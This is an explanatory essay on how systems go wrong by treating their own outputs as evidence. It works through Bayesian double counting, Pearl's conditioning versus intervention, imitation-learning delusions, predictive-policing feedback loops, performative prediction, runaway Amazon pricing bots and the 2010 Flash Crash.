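# How Errors Compound in Systems That Use Their Own Outputs as Evidence

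## What does it mean for a system to take its own output as evidence?

A system takes its own output as evidence when it receives something it said or did earlier and treats it as new information about the world. Suppose a clerk guesses a customer's date of birth, types the guess into a file, and a month later opens the file to check the date. The date in the file matches his guess, but it would have matched whatever he had typed. He has learned nothing about the customer, yet he is now more confident that the date is right.

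Software can make the clerk's mistake too. A trading program can push up a stock's price by buying it, then treat the rise as a sign that other people want the stock. A language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, can guess who wrote a research paper and then build on the guess as if someone had confirmed it.

The clerk is misled by self-generated evidence, which is information that a system treats as a report about the world even though the system's own output or action produced it. Outside evidence, such as the customer's birth certificate, is information about the world that would have been the same whatever the system had said or done. In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input. Many feedback loops are useful. A thermostat, for example, heats a room and then measures the resulting temperature, which it needs to regulate the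 heat. Problems begin when a system misjudges where its input came from, and how far an error then grows depends on how much of it comes back on each round.

### What a second report is worth

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out in detail, it comes down to one multiplication:

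odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

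*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes two doctors who diagnose the same patient, and gives figures for two sources that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a starting probability of 50%. If one doctor reports the disease, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, and the probability rises to 80%. If the other doctor examines the patient separately and agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 4 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

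That second multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth. Among healthy patients, one doctor's false alarm must not make the other's more likely, and among sick patients, the same must hold for missed cases. Two competent doctors will still usually agree, because the same disease causes both diagnoses.

Now suppose the second doctor reads the first diagnosis before giving her own. Pilditch and colleagues assume that a correct first diagnosis halves her error rate, to 10%, and that a wrong one doubles it, to 40%. The chance that she confirms a reported disease is then 0.9 if the patient has it and 0.4 if not. Her agreement has a ratio of 2.25 instead of 4, and raises the probability of disease from 80% to 90%. If she simply copies the first diagnosis, she agrees whether or not the patient has the disease, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The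 entry on *screening off evidence* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, covers this last case. B screens off C from A if learning C tells someone who already knows B nothing more about A.

A report that depends on another can still be useful evidence, depending on how much it adds to what the listener already has. If the second doctor reports the disease after reading a colleague's all-clear, the same model gives a 60% probability of disease, compared with 50% when two doctors disagree without having conferred. Pilditch and colleagues presented 100 people with a contradiction of this kind. The participants did no better than chance at judging which pair of reports gave more support, even when their answers were checked against their own estimates of the error rates.

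A system's own output normally adds no evidence, because the system has already counted the information it had when it produced the output. The output should therefore get a likelihood ratio of 1, like the copied diagnosis. The system makes a mistake when it gives the output the ratio that the same words or act would deserve from someone better informed.

### Seeing and doing

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction between observing a value and setting it with a sprinkler example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. How long the sprinkler runs depends on the time of year, and so does the rain. A visitor who notices that it has been running for ten minutes can infer something about the season, and from that something about the rain. A farmer who sets it to ten minutes himself can't infer either from the running time, though he can conclude,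 as the visitor can, that the pavement is slippery.

The visitor is conditioning, which means updating beliefs on an observation, including beliefs about what caused it. The farmer is intervening, which means he chose the sprinkler setting himself, so he can use it to predict its effects but not to infer its usual causes. In Pearl's notation, the visitor's belief about the season θ after seeing the sprinkler setting a is P(θ | a), and the farmer's is P(θ | do(a)).

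### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) uses this distinction to explain why a system that forecasts well can act badly. It starts from a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A programmer uses the expert's behaviour to build a probabilistic model of three quantities: θ, the number of the box with the prize; a, the number of the box the player opens; and o, the result, +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The model's user sees a and o but not θ.

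The model makes no errors as a forecaster. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, and the model predicts the prize with probability 1.

The programmer then has an imitator play by using the model to choose a box as the expert would, but without information about where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the imitator chooses at random and picks box 1. It then updates exactly as the forecaster did, conditioning on box 1 being the chosen box and predicting with probability 1 that the prize is there. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had picked that box, but half the time the box it picks will contain a frog.

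Treating the choice as an intervention removes the error. A coin toss has no connection with where the prize is, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, and the forecast becomes an average over the two arrangements:

P(o = +1 | do(a)) = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge of the prize had caused it. The imitator makes the same choice without that knowledge, then treats its own choice as evidence about the prize.

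Once the box is open, the two ways of updating lead to these beliefs about where the prize is, where the sums run over both possible arrangements θ′:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened this box if the prize were in box θ. It keeps P(o | θ, a) because what comes out of the box is informative. Ortega and colleagues' rule is that an agent cannot learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

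If a frog jumps out, the intervention formula correctly gives a probability of one that the prize is in the other box. The conditioning formula gives zero divided by zero, because its user had ruled out every arrangement in which a frog was possible and has no hypothesis left to move to.

Real experts are fallible, so the paper also has a noisier version, a slot machine with five arms. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. If an imitator pulls an arm and wins nothing, the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any one rival, should fall to a third of what they were. But an imitator that treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. Together, the two updates double the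 imitator's odds on an arm that just failed to pay out.

In one of the runs with conditioning, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times, and never tried arm 1, which was the best. Those 20 rounds favour arm 3 over arm 1 by about 31 billion to 1 under the conditioning formula, but count against arm 3 by nearly 20,000 to 1 under the intervention formula. The imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with conditioning, while in all three runs with intervention it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. Six runs are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but too few to measure how often conditioning leads the imitator to a wrong arm.

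The damage depends on a hidden cause. If the imitator can see θ, conditioning and intervention give the same forecast, and if its other observations reveal θ almost completely, the two forecasts differ only slightly. Ortega and colleagues think many practical uses avoid serious harm for this reason. Where the cause stays hidden, though, a better model doesn't help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) retells the story with an expert stock trader who has private information and always profits. A model trained on the expert's trades, without the private information, predicts a profit whichever way it trades. But it can't tell whether the expert would buy or sell, so it profits only half the time. Its forecast is always right for the expert's trades in the records, so a larger model trained on more of the same records would make the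 same mistake.

On their analysis, retraining the model on its own actions does help, with the environment supplying the results. They call this a feedback loop too, but this one corrects the model's errors. The new records include purchases that ended in losses, and those losses are outside evidence because the stock was going to fall whether or not the model bought it.

### How the output gets back

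In the box game, the output returns immediately as the imitator's memory of what it chose. In other systems, the output can go through more steps before it returns, and the number of steps affects how hard it is to recognise.

A system's output can return to it most directly through its own records. For a language model, these include the context, the text it reads when producing its next words, which contains its own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They attribute the error to the model reading its own sentences in the same way as the customer's. Records can also outlast a conversation. An agent, a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, may save a conclusion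 and retrieve it days later. In principle, output that returns through records is the easiest to catch, because the system could have attached its provenance, a note of where the information came from, when it wrote the record. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues for keeping such notes when agents help scientists work out causes from data. An agent's suggestion can guide the analysis, but it should stay marked as a suggestion or an assumption, because a fluent explanation is easy to mistake for a finding.

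Asking the same model again doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an agent's act counts as a genuine intervention only if the agent's own control signal sets the variable, independently of the variable's usual causes. Running code or writing to a database can meet this condition, but rephrasing a question to the same language model does not, because the process being examined also produces the answer.

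A system's output can also return to it as a change in the world. The trading program's purchase raises the price, and the program receives that price through the same channel as everybody else's trades. The price data doesn't separate the program's effect from theirs. To recover the outside evidence, the program has to estimate its own effect and subtract it, and the estimate can be wrong. Brains seem to face a similar problem. When the motor system issues a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then allow for the sensations the movement causes instead of attributing them to something outside the body. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

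The longest route by which a system's output returns to it as evidence is through other people's records. Someone repeats a model's statement on a web page, and the model or its successor later reads the page as a source or trains on it. By then the statement has a new author and perhaps new wording, so even a system that labels its own files perfectly would not recognise it. Ortega and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model's text floods the corpus it is retrained on, and argue that retraining would then only confirm its biases. They deduced this from their theory and did not test it experimentally.

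### What it is easy to confuse with

Long tasks often fail because small errors add up, even when the system never uses its own output as evidence. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of going right and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them go right is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. The error rate at step 60 is 1% whether or not step 59 went wrong, and the system's confidence doesn't grow along the way. Self-generated evidence makes errors depend on one another, so one way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the error rate just after a mistake with the rate just after a correct step. A higher rate after mistakes doesn't prove that self-generated evidence is the cause, since some stretches of a task are harder than others, but an equal rate is strong evidence against it.

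A self-fulfilling prediction is different because its confirmation is real. When depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause it to fail. The same thing happens in the box game if a helper waits until the imitator has chosen and then puts the prize in that box. The choice now determines where the prize goes, and Ortega and colleagues show that the intervention calculation itself gives certainty of a prize. We therefore can't tell whether an agent's confidence after its own act is a delusion unless we know whether the act caused the outcome. A single trade can involve both, since the program's purchase can make the price rise as it predicted even though its belief that other investors want the stock remains false.

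Finally, deliberate manipulation involves someone who wants a false belief to take hold. The imitator with its box has no such aim and misleads only itself. A confident falsehood from a language model is therefore poor evidence of an intention to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a much higher standard, requiring causal evidence that one of the system's own objectives produced the deceptive behaviour, and reports no known experiment that meets it. Manipulation and self-generated evidence can still occur together if an outsider plants a false record and the system then copies it, retrieves the copies and counts each one as a new report. The outsider is responsible for the first record, but the confidence that builds up afterwards comes from the system's own copying.

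## When does a single error fade, and when does it grow?

### Counting the same report more than once

A warehouse manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a delivery has gone missing, which is odds of 1 to 4. A driver then reports it missing, and his reports have a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. Over the next week the manager reads about the missing delivery in an email, a meeting note and a weekly summary. All three repeat what the driver said, so his estimate should stay at 50%. If he treats them as three new reports and forgets that he has already counted the driver's, he multiplies the original odds by 4 three times and ends at 16 to 1, or 94%.

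This mistake is called double counting. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which has to combine many overlapping indicators, illustrates it with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it.

There is a formula for reports that are only partly dependent, like the diagnosis of a doctor who has already read a colleague's. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give it for k sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, where any two errors have correlation ρ. Together the sources are worth

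k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0, three sources are worth three, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth one. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Someone who counts every repetition in full has no such ceiling.

Counting each source only once can also be wrong. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports from two sources, each report right 65% of the time, and told the models how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. When three reports from a source agree, they should count as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and 1 only if they are copies. In the 744 test cases with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always followed an instruction to count each source once, and their answers were further from the correct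 probability than their answers without it.

### Loop gain

The manager reads three copies and then stops. In a feedback loop the copies keep arriving. Loop gain, written g, is the size of the error that returns after one round, divided by the size of the error that went in. An error of 1 returns as g, then as g², then as g³. If the system adds each return to what it already has, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

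as long as g is at least 0 and less than 1. At a gain of 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. At a gain of 1, every round adds another full copy of the error, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each return is also larger than the one before.

Some systems overwrite the old value instead of adding to it, as a shop does when it replaces yesterday's price with today's. After n rounds, the error is then gⁿ times its original size, so it shrinks towards zero if the gain g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1.

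With a gain below 1, the error eventually levels off, but it may still be large. Suppose the manager gives his second reading of the driver's report half the weight of the first, his third a quarter, and so on, which is a gain of 0.5. Weight here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms turn the multiplications in Bayes' rule into sums. Together his readings count as much as two reports, and he ends at 80% instead of 50%. With a gain of 0.9, they count as much as ten reports, and his odds end at 262,144 to 1.

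It's also hard to tell from the first few rounds whether a loop's gain is above or below 1. With a gain of 0.9, the first three terms of the sum add up to 2.71, and with a gain of 1.1 they add up to 3.31. After fifty terms, the totals are 9.9 and about 1,160.

### The $23 million biology book

In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

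Eisen followed the prices and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a loop gain of about 1.27. At that rate, a price of $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which Eisen saw on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen assumed that somebody had finally noticed.

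Each rule makes sense alone. The seller profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and charged enough to buy profnath's if an order came in. Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1, which nobody could have found by checking only one of the programs. If bordeebook had added less than about 0.17% to profnath's price, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

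Each program used its rival's price as information about the market, although the rival had calculated that price from the program's own price. The used copies were outside evidence of the book's value, but neither rule took them into account.

### Patrols that follow their own records

A price can keep rising, but the number of officers a police department sends to one place can't exceed the number it has. If the loop gain is too high, all of them can end up there.

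Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they come across, and those records go into later forecasts. A district with more patrols can therefore produce more records without having more crime.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for crimes recorded in district B. Each day, the department draws a ball at random and sends its only officer to the district of that colour. The officer finds a crime with probability equal to the district's true crime rate. The department then returns the ball, and adds another of the same colour if the officer found a crime. Either way, it learns nothing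 that day about the other district.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. In the long run, the share of red balls settles on a random value, and the balls the urn started with affect which values are likely. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the numbers of past incidents that Ensign and colleagues took from two Oakland districts, the share will almost certainly settle close to 62%.

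More patrols don't correct an error in a district's share, because a district with 62% of the patrols produces, on average, 62% of the new records. Its expected share tomorrow is therefore the same as today's, so the error has a loop gain of exactly 1.

The error grows when the districts' crime rates differ. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model all patrols eventually go to B. If the patrols are evenly split, B produces 52.4% of the new records. Once B has 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and so on. The department counts B's higher crime rate again each time because it never adjusts for the extra patrols it has already sent there.

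The proof concerns the limit, and with rates this close, the proportions approach it extremely slowly. Each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills up. A typical run that starts with one ball of each colour would need tens of billions of recorded crimes before B had 90% of them.

Discarding old records makes the process much faster, because it keeps the urn small. PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, uses only a recent window of records. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used estimates of drug use to set the crime rates of the two Oakland districts at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, then ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 simulated days each. The urn converged on sending every patrol to the first district, which had only 56.7% of the crime.

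### What residents' reports change

Police also learn about crime from residents' calls. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their calls are outside evidence. In this version of the urn, the department adds balls every day for calls from both districts, but it adds balls for discovered crimes only from the district it patrolled.

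Let w be the weight of residents' reports, 1 − w the weight of crimes that officers discover, and λ_A and λ_B the true crime rates. District A's long-run share of the balls, x, then satisfies

x / (1 − x) = (λ_A / λ_B) × (x + w(1 − x)) / ((1 − x) + wx)

If w is 1, the last fraction disappears and the patrols match the crime rates. If w is 0, the only solutions with unequal rates are 0% and 100%. For the two Oakland districts, without the disappearance of old balls, the equation gives these results:

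| Weight of residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the first district | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 57% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% |

Even a small amount of outside evidence prevents the first district from receiving all the patrols. With equal weights, the remaining error is about three percentage points. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports remove the error completely only if the department ignores what its officers discover.

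But outside evidence can also be inaccurate, for example when victims in some districts rarely call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which forecasting models predicted fewer hot spots wherever victims reported less, regardless of the true crime rate. That error can arise without a feedback loop, so removing the effect of patrols from the records would not correct it.

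### Correcting for the patrols

Suppose the department sends 90% of its patrols to A and 10% to B. Even if the crime rates are equal, it should expect officers to discover nine times as many crimes in A. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that its district receives, which means 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B. If both districts have the crime rate λ, the expected number of records the department keeps each day is

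from A: 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ

from B: 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ

In the urn, the department draws a second ball after a discovery and adds the new ball only if the two draws have different colours. The patrol shares then cancel out, and the records that remain are in proportion to the true crime rates.

Survey statisticians solve the same problem without throwing data away. They weight each record in inverse proportion to the chance of collecting it, a method known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Either way, the department corrects for its own choice of district before learning from what the officer found there, much as the intervention formula did for the player who opened a box at random.

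The corrected urns settled close to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol's published algorithm, in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle on the true rates. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true rates. The correction only filters the records that go into the program, so a police department could apply it without changing the program.

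The filtering depends on officers discovering crime in proportion to the true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences in one district and overlook them in another, the filtered records will have the same bias. The department also has to keep sending some patrols to every district, because it can't reweight records it never collected.

### Oakland in simulation, Los Angeles in the field

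Two well-known studies of predictive policing seem to disagree about whether the loop matters, but they measured different things.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's algorithm to the Oakland police's records of drug crime and recorded where it would have sent patrols on each day of 2011. Estimates from a national health survey put drug use at similar rates across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm mostly chose places that the police records already over-represented. Its choices would have exposed black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

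This first result shows that the algorithm reproduces a bias in the records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation that increased observed crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between the places it targeted and the rest of the city, compared with a run on the original records.

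The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the forecasts respond if patrols find more crime, but not how much more crime real patrols find. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported another objection from PredPol, which said it did not forecast drug crime at all, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She argued that the loop doesn't depend on the type of crime or on the estimates of drug use. Even if a department started with representative records, they would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts and found additional crime.

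The field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which the news organisation The Markup (2021) describes as research by PredPol's founders. Three divisions of the Los Angeles police took part between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with twenty small target areas. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

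Over 510 usable days, Brantingham and colleagues compared days when an algorithm chose the target areas with days when analysts chose them. They found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days, but more crime happened in the areas it chose. The number of arrests per crime on those days was about the same as on the analysts' days in two divisions and lower in the third.

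The trial is good evidence that using the algorithm instead of analysts did not change who was arrested, but it is a weak test of the loop. The forecasts used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. In the urn model, that puts w close to 1, where the loop has little effect. The comparison could also have missed a distortion that built up over months. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random, so if the analysts used the same crime records as the algorithm, the distortion would have affected both and cancelled out. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols become concentrated after long use.

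Brantingham and colleagues warn against extending their result to forecasts that use arrests or discretionary crimes. If the system had learned from arrests, the doubled arrests would have raised its forecast for the same areas.

Human analysts and simpler methods have the same problem. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to the places with the most recorded crime. Both had the feedback loop, and although the predictive software was less biased on average over the 300 days, its bias grew faster, so it might be more biased over a longer period. In some simulations, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the shift in Oakland.

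### When retraining settles down

The urn is one case of a more general problem. Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank later trains a new model on the results. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict, and work out when repeated retraining converges.

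Their condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two describe the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A small γ means many models fit the data almost equally well, so a slight shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

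Take two models and let each produce its own data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if each is then retrained on those data, the distance between the new models is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. That makes εβ/γ an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below 1, which is the same as

ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model. A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data that it produces gives the same model back.

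At or above the threshold, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A road could behave like this if every driver avoided it after a forecast of heavy traffic and used it after a forecast of light traffic. Each retraining reverses the forecast, and no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank whose loan applicants adjust their financial records to suit its credit model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their records only a little, but diverged when they could change them a lot.

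### Why a stable point can be wrong

Stability only means that a model's predictions match the data it produces. An urn model that sends every patrol to district B is also stable, because all new records then come from B, even though district A still has crime.

A second example from Perdomo and colleagues, the toss of a biased coin, makes it possible to calculate the error. In terms of the bank, suppose 60% of a group of borrowers would default if the forecast had no influence on them. Suppose also that each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% raises the actual default rate by a quarter of a point. The bank starts with a forecast of 60%, which is ten points above 50%, and observes defaults of 62.5%. It retrains, forecasts 62.5%, and observes 63.1%. The loop gain is 0.25, so the forecast settles at

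50% + 10% / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 63.3%

This is the same sum as before, with the ten points in place of the original error of 1. At 63.3%, the forecast exactly matches the default rate under the bank's current policy, so checking it against the bank's new records will find no error. But if the bank takes 63.3% as these borrowers' original risk, it is wrong by 3.3 points, all caused by its own forecasts. To discover that, the bank would need outside evidence, such as the default rate among similar borrowers whose interest rate did not depend on the forecast.

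The stable forecast isn't the most accurate one either. If a second group mirrors the first, with a 40% default rate before forecasts have any influence, the forecasts with the smallest average squared error are 70% for the first group and 30% for the second. The 70% forecast is five points too high, since it produces a default rate of only 65%. Its average squared error is still smaller than the stable forecast's, because it moves the default rate further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A bank that minimised its squared error would therefore cause extra defaults in the first group.

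When predictions have only a weak influence, the gap between the stable model and the most accurate one has to be small. Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap that is proportional to the sensitivity ε. With a stronger influence, the stable model can be the one with the largest prediction error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem where that model is the only stable point whenever ε is greater than γ/(2β). Retraining still converges up to γ/β, so in this problem it reliably leads to the worst model when ε is between those two values.

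## How have trading systems misread the effects of their own trades?

A trader's own orders affect the price and also add to trading volume, the number of shares or contracts that change hands. A seller who doesn't allow for their own trades can mistake the extra volume for demand from other people.

### Selling at 9% of volume

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so its price follows the stock market. The company was selling the contracts to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. The E-mini fell by about 5% within a quarter of an hour and recovered less than half an hour later. Traders call the episode the Flash Crash.

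Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Their official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

Someone who offers 75,000 contracts at once soon runs out of buyers at a good price, so traders usually split a large order into small pieces and spread them out over time. This program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it would complete the order. If 20,000 contracts had been traded in the last minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next.

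The rule makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy. But volume counts trades, and one contract can trade many times. Suppose a dealer buys a contract from the program and sells it to a second dealer, who sells it to a third. Volume has risen by three, although only one contract has come onto the market and nobody has yet bought it to keep. The 9% rule counts all three trades as evidence of demand and makes the program sell faster, even though the program made the first trade itself and the other two happened only because of it.

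The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

### From 2:32 to 2:51

Traders were already uneasy that afternoon, mainly because of the European debt crisis. The Dow Jones index had fallen about 2.5%, and the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

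High-frequency traders were among the first to buy what the program sold. These firms use fast computers to buy and sell constantly, and they hold very little at any one time. Some long-term investors also bought contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

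The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally carry. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of all trading. The program sold faster as volume rose, although the CFTC and SEC point out that long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

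With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then began passing contracts to one another, which the official report compares to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. The remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

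At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to stop a cascade of sell orders from moving the E-mini's price outside a range of six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. By then, some of the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had come in, so the price steadied and soon began to rise.

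The program kept selling after the pause ended the fall. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, almost three times as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The price still rose because enough buyers had returned to absorb the contracts at that speed.

### How the fall spread to individual shares

Other firms' systems also used the steep fall in the E-mini as evidence. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their computers to stop trading if prices moved too far. When the computers stopped, staff had to decide whether the prices were real. Some wondered if the data were faulty. Others told the investigators that seeing so many securities fall at once had made them fear a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

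No such catastrophe had occurred, but the suspicion was reasonable. A sudden fall across the whole market usually has an outside cause, and nobody could tell from a price chart alone that this one came largely from the way orders were being traded. Some firms responded by offering worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether, which left even fewer buyers.

Stop-loss orders made matters worse. An investor who places one asks a broker to sell if the price drops to a certain level. The order is meant to limit losses when something has gone wrong with the investment, but a drop to that level triggers it whatever the cause, and the resulting sale can push the price down to the level of the next investor's order. Many of these orders reached the market after 2:45, when the E-mini was already recovering, but there were hardly any buyers for them.

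Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes, which firms had entered only because the rules required them to quote something. The exchanges cancelled the trades that evening.

### How strong was the loop?

Kyle's (2014) lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, explicitly describe the loop, in which hot-potato trading raised the volume and the higher volume sped up the sale. Neither the slides nor the official report estimates the loop gain, but a simple model suggests what would make the loop run away.

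Suppose that each contract the program sells sets off m further trades within the minute. One extra contract then adds 1 + m to the volume, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that. The loop gain is therefore

g = 0.09 × (1 + m)

The last column of this table adds up all the sales that eventually follow from one extra contract, including that contract itself:

| Further trades per contract sold (m) | Loop gain | Total sales from one extra contract |
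|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 11 | 1.08 | no limit |

If nobody resells, the program's response to its own trades has little effect. The feedback gain exceeds 1 only when each contract sets off more than about ten further trades.

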